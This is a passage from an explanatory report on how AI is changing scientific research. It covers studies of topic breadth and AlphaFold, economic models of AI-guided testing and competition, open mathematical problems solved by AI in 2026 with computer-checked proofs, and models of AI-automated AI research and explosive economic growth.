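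Hao and colleagues reached their finding about narrower topics with a second language model, which placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space so that papers with similar titles and abstracts lay close together. In each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random and measured the distance from each set's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers.

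This comparison of two kinds of paper does not show that science as a whole has narrowed over time, although the study's abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics. Adding AI papers to the literature cannot by itself reduce the range of topics it covers. Science would narrow only if researchers moved to topics that suit AI and nobody was left to study the others. Shared vocabulary may also explain some of the 4.63%, since abstracts that mention neural networks resemble each other somewhat, whatever their subject.

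Still, the difference went the same way in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that many people are working separately on the same popular problems. But the papers citing an individual AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper.

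### Why both findings can be true

The two studies looked at tools that differ in how well they work where data is scarce. Most AI tools work best where researchers have already collected plenty of data, so they tend to draw people towards well-studied problems. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because he can see there. AlphaFold also learned from well-studied proteins, but it worked about as well on others. Its average confidence was 87.8 out of 100 for proteins with an experimental structure and 87.5 for those without. By publishing its predictions, DeepMind created data where there had been almost none. Hill and Stein compare this to a floodlight.

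A biologist who looks up a predicted structure has little reason to mention AI in a paper's title or abstract, and even in 2024 only about 2% of protein papers cited one of the main AlphaFold papers. Hao and colleagues would probably have classified most papers that used predicted structures as not using AI. If AlphaFold led these biologists to new subjects, it would have broadened the group of non-AI papers and made the AI papers look narrower by comparison.

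The studies also measured breadth on different scales. Biologists could study thousands more proteins without moving far on a map of all science, because papers about obscure enzymes read much alike.

AI can therefore broaden research when it supplies information about neglected subjects, and narrow it when it mainly helps people use data they already have. Neither study covers much of the time since language models became able to work as agents, so the balance may have changed.

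### AI as a ranking of untested combinations

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) models AI's role in search. The model starts with a researcher who can combine only the knowledge they can access. AI can help this researcher find more of the relevant knowledge or predict which combinations will work.

In *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022), an AI system trained on past successes and failures ranks the untested combinations by their predicted chance of success. People test them from the top of the ranking and stop when the expected gain from the next test no longer covers its cost.

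An invented example shows how the ranking affects the amount of testing. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidate materials work, each test costs $1 million and each success is worth $20 million. A test then pays for itself only if the chance of success is at least 5%.

| Quality of the ranking | Candidates worth testing | Successes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking: each candidate has a 1% chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
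| Fair: the top 100 include 8 that work | 100 | 8 | $60 million |
| Good: the top 20 include 8 that work | 20 | 8 | $140 million |

A fair ranking creates more work for the testing laboratory than no ranking, but a good ranking removes most of that work. Agrawal and colleagues found that the effect on testing also depends on the type of innovation. A firm that needs only one working material can stop at the first success, which in this example would take about 11 tests on average with the fair ranking and about 2 with the good one.

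A ranking also reflects the gaps in its data. Tests in a little-explored area are less likely to succeed, so a firm that follows the ranking will avoid them, even though the results would improve everyone's later predictions. Firms also have little incentive to publish failed experiments. Agrawal and colleagues treat both problems as market failures that public policy should address. AlphaFold benefited from an existing partial solution. Since the 1990s, structural biologists have had to deposit their structures in a public archive to publish papers about them.

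### Competition and the distance between ideas

In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, the shift from bolder combinations back to safer ones comes from each firm's choice of the distance d between the ideas it combines. For example, two branches of chemistry might be close together, and physics and finance far apart. Combinations of more distant ideas succeed less often but add more to knowledge and profit when they succeed. The successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it.

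The firm chooses the distance at which

h − s − (u/e) × H/(r + H) = 0

- h is the proportional gain in the value of a success from going slightly further.
- s is the proportional loss in the success rate.
- u is the proportional increase in opportunities for later researchers.
- e measures how much additional firms get in each other's way.
- H is the number of innovations per year in the whole economy.
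- r is the yearly discount rate.

At this distance, the extra value of a bolder success exactly offsets the lower chance of achieving it and the earlier arrival of rivals.

When AI does a larger share of research tasks, the chance of success rises at every distance, and rises proportionally more for distant combinations, so s falls. AI also helps rivals, which shortens monopolies, so H rises. At a discount rate of 5%, a monopoly that lasts 20 years on average is worth 10 years of profit, while one that lasts 2 years on average is worth less than 2 years of profit.

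Further automation makes firms choose nearer combinations if and only if the following holds, in slightly simplified notation:

D × S < D × τχ(1 − χ) × L + B × [r × L + (r + H) × C]

- S is how much further automation reduces the penalty for distance, s.
- L is the proportional rise in the success rate at the current distance.
- C is the proportional fall in the cost of research.
- τ is u/e, and χ is H/(r + H).
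- D and B are weights that are never negative. D reflects how strongly the entry of more firms reduces the return on research, and B how strongly it pushes firms towards nearer combinations.

The left side is the special help that AI gives to distant combinations. The first term on the right is the effect of faster innovation by existing rivals. The second is the effect of new rivals, who enter because research has become cheaper and more productive. Firms turn back towards nearer ideas when these two competitive effects together outweigh the special help.

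The reversal depends on the assumption that a distant success opens up more follow-on research than a nearby one, and so attracts the rivals who will displace it. Without that assumption, u is zero, the right side of the condition disappears, and more automation never makes firms less bold. Faster competition alone would not cause the reversal, because it would reduce the value of every success in the same proportion. Bazzichi and colleagues illustrate the assumption with econophysics, which applies methods from physics to economic problems and offers new links to both subjects, but they do not measure how common such cases are.

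They ran simulations with two main sets of numbers:

| | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in follow-on opportunities per unit of distance (θ) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Elasticity of the knowledge gain with respect to distance (η) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Congestion among firms (δ) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of tasks automated when distance peaks | about 80% | about 25% |
| Share of tasks automated when growth peaks | growth keeps rising | about 70% |

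The turning point moves from 80% to 25% when the assumed numbers change, and Bazzichi and colleagues fitted neither set of numbers to data. It disappeared when they set congestion high enough. The model therefore shows that a reversal is possible, but not when to expect one. It also shows that research can become less radical without slowing growth, because frequent small innovations can add up to more than occasional large ones.

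Firms in the model are often too cautious from society's point of view because they ignore the benefits to later researchers and consumers. With automation and the number of firms held constant, a somewhat greater distance would raise welfare whenever each success increases the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%, which is true of nearly any real innovation.

The economist Joshua Gans found a different sequence in two papers from 2025, *A Quest for AI Knowledge* and *Growth in AI Knowledge*. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise them, AI in these models fills gaps between things people already know. While AI is weak or moderately capable, it mainly makes work in well-understood areas cheaper, so scientists do more incremental research. Once it is capable enough, they turn to more novel questions. Growth can then slow, because new knowledge is spread more thinly.

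Gans expects research to become bolder as AI improves, while Bazzichi and colleagues expect it to become bolder and then more cautious as AI does more of the work. Both can be right, because Gans considers how capable AI is and Bazzichi and colleagues consider how many tasks it performs. Capability and the number of tasks are both rising, so the two models together don't settle whether research will become bolder or more cautious. AlphaFold fits Gans's account fairly well. The 2018 version won its competition but was not accurate enough to replace experiments, and the shift towards neglected proteins came after the much better 2020 version. The case provides little evidence about the competitive pressures in Bazzichi and colleagues' model, because DeepMind gave AlphaFold's predictions away and academic biologists work largely for recognition rather than monopoly profits.

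### Testing as the bottleneck in drug discovery

A better ranking is of little use to a laboratory that cannot test the ranking's recommendations. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example can run only 10 tests a year. It would average 0.8 successes with the fair ranking and 4 with the good one, but even a perfect ranking could not give it more than 10. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, likewise warn that the gains from AI may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity. This limit on testing is close to Weitzman's limit on how many ideas people can develop. It affects drug research much more than mathematics, where a computer can check many proofs.

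Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Developers first establish that the protein matters in a disease, then look for molecules that bind to it, then test the best ones in animals and finally in people. Knowing the protein's structure helps most with the search for molecules, because developers can simulate which ones might fit before they test any.

Hill and Stein used a public database of binding tests to repeat their comparison of solved and unsolved proteins. They estimated that tests on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 2% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. This is consistent with no change, but also with an effect as large as the average one on basic research. The database also misses much of the testing by drug companies, which often keep the results private.

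Hill and Stein think the explanation is probably that a structure is not enough to start a drug programme. Before developers pay for binding tests, biologists have to find out what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, for instance by disabling its gene in cells or animals. That work seems to be under way. By 2024, papers on the role of proteins in disease had risen by 60% or more for the unsolved proteins relative to the solved ones, so drug tests may follow after a delay. Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of nearly all the proteins that matter for medicine. They cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%.

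Expertise also affects how much a firm gains from AI predictions. Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies of drug companies in which AI sped up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and at firms that knew enough about the field to filter out false positives.

Even with better predictions, most of the later steps in drug development remain. According to *Superhuman Science*, Moderna used AI to help choose the genetic sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine, and had the sequence two days after Chinese authorities published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after an exceptionally fast eleven months of testing, manufacturing and review. Saquinavir, the first drug to block the HIV enzyme protease, took about six years to reach approval in 1995, instead of the usual 10 to 15, because regulators had created faster review procedures during the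 AIDS epidemic. Some of the delay in drug development therefore depends on rules and funding, which governments can change without advances in AI.

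## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

During 2026, AI systems solved dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a complete formal proof quickly and at little cost. A new drug, by contrast, needs years of trials. The solutions that mathematicians have described so far mostly combine known methods in unexpected ways. People can now confirm many results much faster than they can understand them.

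### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most they resolved in any one of those years was four.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

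A ranking by mentions favours famous problems, which AI companies have an obvious reason to target. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release alone contained apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems.

Counts like these can include problems that were solved earlier. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier, but nobody had noticed (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Such an oversight is less likely with the 100 most-discussed problems, because many people watch them.

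The largest single batch came in October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. By OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch, as cited in *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for research mathematics.

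The average result took about three hours of computing on OpenAI's most expensive ChatGPT plan, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 including those failures, compared with $100,000 or more to find one protein structure by experiment. OpenAI has not explained how it chose the 4,000 problems, so the success rate might be quite different on other problems.

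### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in. A referee has to reconstruct those steps, which takes a lot of expert time, and can miss a mistake. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes a meeting at Harvard in June where 30 mathematicians graded AI answers to just ten problems. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four AI systems they tested.

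With a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. The program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author can write the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b), also twice a whole number. Lean would accept this proof only if the author also supplied the rule that turns 2a + 2b into 2(a + b), or took it from a library of earlier proofs.

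The proof passes or fails regardless of who wrote it or how plausible it looks, and anyone can rerun the check. This makes it worthwhile to test ideas that will probably fail. In the earlier laboratory example, a $1 million test was worth running only if it had at least a 5% chance of success. At $1,000 a test, a 1 in 20,000 chance would be enough.

Some problems can be solved without a formal proof. Epoch AI, a research group, collects unsolved problems for which a short program can check any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid in moments, because there are only about 223,000 pairs of rows to compare. But there are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill the grid, which is far too many to try.

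Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, but AI now does much of it. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that in August an earlier OpenAI model solved ten open problems for about $2,000 of computing in total, then wrote the formal versions. Alpöge and Claude also posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page reports that it was checked in under 48 hours.

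Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs, which a computer can check, for 42% of the results in the October release. In November, the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, put the share of papers with such code at about 45%. Experts have to check the rest by hand.

A complete formal proof can still prove the wrong statement. If the example had defined an even number as a multiple of four, Lean would still have accepted the theorem, but it would have been about different numbers. People therefore have to check the definitions and the statement, though not the whole proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This check was easy for one of the most important results, because its statement took nine lines and used a standard definition from Lean's shared library.

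### Known methods in new places

That result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in full about six weeks later. The hypothesis concerns zeros that lie in a vertical strip, and until October mathematicians could exclude them only from very thin regions near its edges. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. The 199-page paper includes a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers in a set survive certain conditions, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, considered the result very strong and said nobody had expected it without a proof of the full hypothesis.

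Roman Sauer recognised his own work in two of the other solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, he describes a trick he had used several times. It replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer and Sabine Braun had applied it to a question about curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. OpenAI's model used the trick and their papers to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

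Quanta Magazine reports that in May an AI system disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The system used ideas from a distant field, and within weeks people had improved on the result.

These solutions are all recombinations, much like the laser printer. AI seems especially useful for recombination because few mathematicians know two distant fields well, which is the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones describes. The sample is small, though, and leans towards solutions that somebody could quickly recognise, since a proof based on an unfamiliar idea would take longer to appreciate.

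The figures do not support the idea that AI's main strength in mathematics is finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Some mathematicians had expected AI to be strongest at this. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trial and error, while a proof has to cover every case. In July, *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* quoted a mathematician at Imperial College London who had made this observation. djbinder later found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release they made up 21%.

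Some of the new results also build on others in the release. Four other papers cite the weaker Riemann result. The solution to another famous problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other results in the release. An error in either result could invalidate that solution too, so formal checking becomes more valuable as AI systems build on each other's work.

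### Understanding as the new limit

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, announced it on September 11, and a week later it had over 7,000 signatures. About a week before the announcement, AI had solved another of the field's biggest problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

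The medallists accept that AI can solve important problems, but they object that solving problems is only a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), sets out this objection in detail. In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea on the way. Others then discussed and simplified the idea, sometimes over decades, until students could learn it. If companies compete to produce answers quickly, more problems can be solved without any improvement in understanding. The medallists also complain about rushed papers that fail to credit earlier work, and they worry about training, because students develop their abilities by working on problems.

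AI is already part of ordinary mathematical research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*. Some of this rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use. Unlike the October manuscripts, these papers still have human authors, who presumably understand most of what they publish.

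Henry Wilton, who cares about more than ten of the problems on OpenAI's list, expects checking and digesting those proofs to take months. He told Proofs and Prompts that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite papers that are hard to follow and fill in missing citations. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding the major results. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), welcomed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but told students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics is "not a race to be the first to prove something by button pressing".

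Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematics outgrew individual understanding long ago. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages. No one person can fully absorb it, and groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way. This is a fair point about individuals, but each person who wrote part of the classification proof understood that part.

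AI might also explain proofs to people. A system that can write out every step of a proof can probably restate it for a beginner or answer a reader's questions at any hour, which few authors have time to do. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti expects AI to take over every role that people hope to keep for human mathematicians.

Better explanations would help a great deal, but Lean can check a proof and not an informal explanation of why it works, so a reader could come away with a neat but mistaken picture. Reading would also still take years. At one paper a week, one person would need almost 14 years to read the 722 manuscripts, or about seven if better explanations halved the work. Mathematicians can divide the papers among themselves, but this would make them more specialised.

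AI systems can already use mathematical results that few people have read, so human understanding may not limit the growth of mathematics for much longer. But it still limits what people can do with those results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas. Aaronson sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave both understanding and application to AI.

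### Technologies that need physical tests

One of the October results, a theoretically faster method for computing the Fourier transform, is far from a useful product. Phones and medical scanners perform this calculation constantly. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for n data points. The new one replaces log n with log n to the power of 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if each step took no longer than before. Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon.

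Outside mathematics, results are easiest to check when the work happens entirely inside a computer. Engineers can write a formal statement of what a program or a chip circuit should do and have a computer check a proof that the design does it. AI's mathematical abilities can also cause harm, since AI has found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption.

Security flaws in software are also fairly easy to test, because a researcher can often show that a flaw is real by attacking a copy of the program. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that discoveries of these flaws had risen sharply, though AI received credit for only a small share of the rise in some large products. Databases of flaws that attackers had used grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws, so a rise in real discoveries does not necessarily have an equally large effect on the world.

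A proof about a physical machine covers only the description that engineers give the computer. For the jet engine described earlier, it could show that the control program always opens the bleed valves when the sensors report a surge, but not that the sensors work when coated with ice or that the valves still move after 10,000 flights. Engineers have to test those things on a rig or in the air, and even with AI, 10,000 flights would take far longer than an afternoon. A simulation can replace some of these tests, but only after engineers have compared it with enough real tests to trust it.

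## AI research carried out by AI, and its effect on economic growth

AI research is done mostly on computers, and its results include better tools for AI research. As AI systems take over more of the work, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Economists disagree about how strong this feedback is and how far it would spread beyond software. In one 2026 model, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and a little of the research in other fields. In another, which extends past trends in automation, the American economy is growing by only 2.5% a year in 2075. AI already seems to be speeding up research at one leading company, but agents working alone still do poorly at inventing new methods.

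### The feedback loop in one sector

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen once AI could do all AI research. Soon afterwards, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. These could improve the design, training and data of the next systems without waiting for new factories. But ideas also get harder to find, so this cycle of AI improving AI speeds up only if research effort grows enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

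A simple equation shows when that happens:

progress per year = A^φ × R^λ

- A is the quality of AI software.
- R is the amount of research.
- φ measures how the level already reached affects further progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.
- λ measures how much extra research helps at any one time. If it is 1, doubling the research doubles progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.

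While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good lets the same computers do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A. Progress is then proportional to A^(φ+λ). Dividing by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1), which rises with A only if φ + λ is more than 1.

| φ + λ | Each doubling of A, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
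|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months |

In the last row, all the doublings together take 7.7 years, after which A is infinite. No real technology could become infinite, so the result means that growth would speed up until something outside the equation stopped it.

Nobody can observe φ and λ directly, but past growth provides some evidence about them. If software quality and research have both grown steadily, (1 − φ) times the growth rate of quality equals λ times the growth rate of research. Quality has therefore grown faster than research only if φ + λ is above 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a φ of −2 and a λ of 1 for the economy as a whole, based on the earlier study of falling research productivity. These add up to −1, far below the threshold, so software research would need much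 better returns than the economy as a whole to accelerate by itself.

### Feedback between sectors

Software research might also benefit from research in other sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software might speed up chip design, for example, and better chips would let companies run more automated researchers. The model also has an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

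A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the connections between sectors matter. Suppose a 1% advance in software enables enough extra research to advance software by a further 0.8% and chips by 0.3%, while a 1% advance in chips leads to a further 0.8% in chips and 0.3% in software. Either sector would slow down on its own, because each advance would lead to a smaller one. But when both sectors advance by 1%, the combined effect is a further 1.1% advance in each, so growth accelerates.

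Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. The simulation doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all software research, but it suggests that growth could become explosive before AI does most of the research in other fields.

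They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That condition may not hold, because Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence suggests that machines take over tasks slowly.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat AI as the latest stage of automation. In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them necessary:

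Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum and the other tasks still limit Y. If every task except one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of that one task.

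If AI made tasks that account for a share s of GDP infinitely productive and nothing else changed, the formula implies that GDP would grow by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of American GDP. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so making software infinitely productive would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP.

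| σ | Gain in GDP from infinite software | Gain in GDP from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The paper gives 18% rather than 19%. Both figures are calculated as if people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. The calculation also leaves out any discoveries that infinite cognitive work might produce. Jones and Tonetti include these in their simulations of the future.

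The history of computing suggests that a technology can improve enormously while its share of the economy stays small. In a talk based on *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Charles Jones noted that he carries 100 million times more transistors in his pocket than in the early 1970s. Yet computers account for only a few per cent of American GDP, because their prices have fallen so fast. Jones also warns that weak links, which delay the benefits of AI, may be points of attack.

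If infinite productivity at a fixed set of tasks adds so little, long-run growth has to come from machines taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. An earlier summary of their work, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation.

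These estimates rely on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over by various dates. Using its answers, they estimated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. When they halved the measured rate of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points.

### Simulated dates for an explosion

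Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. In the first, machines keep their past lead of 3.6 percentage points a year. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration.

In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the version Jones presented in May, growth reaches 13% by 2040. This simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so the number of years the process takes is more informative than the calendar dates.

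Both simulations include feedback from output to research. Jones and Tonetti summarise its strength as a number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. In a rough calculation with Φ at 2.06, income becomes infinite in 23 years, but in the full simulation this takes about 40 years because people still have to do the last few tasks until machines can.

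In the first simulation, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year. That comes to 19% a year, though the economy approaches this rate extremely slowly. If Φ were 0.90 instead, growth would settle at 9%, and if Φ were above 1, growth would explode. Small errors in the data can therefore change the long-run forecast greatly, but they affect the forecast for the next few decades less.

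Some work may always need people. Jones and Tonetti don't expect machines to be able to help a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewire a renovated building for at least several decades. If machines could never do 3% of tasks, growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the first simulation, however, that future would be indistinguishable from full automation for the next 75 years.

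### Objections to the weak-link forecast

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever holds them back. The model also cannot represent AI research that mainly improves AI. It bases φ and λ on the past, although AI may make it easier to find and combine earlier discoveries. The essay suggests adding AI agents as a separate kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would ease the shortage of human labour.

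These are reasonable objections, but the essay does not calculate how much they would change the dates. Davidson and colleagues address one of them by separating software research from other research in their model.

The two models are closer than their dates suggest. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks, many of them physical, rather than about whether weak links exist. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, if labour's share of income stays constant, each 1% annual fall in the share of tasks done by people adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth. That share initially falls by 1.7% a year in their first simulation and 4% in the second. If it fell by 20% a year, automation would add nearly 30 points to growth, even with a σ of 0.3.

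### Splitting research among many agents

Even AI that could do every research task might be unable to do research arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that duplicating a factory doubles its output, but duplicating a research team doesn't double the number of discoveries if both teams discover the same thing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", which includes software that coordinates a team of AI agents. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

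Part of the problem is that some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, 10 of them spent on steps that must be done one after another. A hundred agents could finish it in about 11 days, but a million would still need 10. Faster chips could shorten those 10 days.

Agents also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. They can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces human researchers. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and he suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have.

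What happens after the one-time gain depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Outcome once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The explosion happens as in the usual models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
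| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

Historical data alone therefore cannot show that an explosion will happen. If AI software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, Trammell's model rules out an explosion from software research on a fixed stock of inputs. If it has improved faster, any of the three outcomes is possible. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept up, but the number of researchers has never grown as fast as it could with AI. He still considers a technological explosion probable, partly because AI researchers could become individually more capable as well as more numerous.

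### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that the feedback has begun. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

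Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

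METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the feedback will strengthen. Tools that make researchers more productive speed up progress at first whether φ + λ is 0.8 or 1.2, so a single doubling of the pace is not enough to tell which side of the threshold AI research is on.

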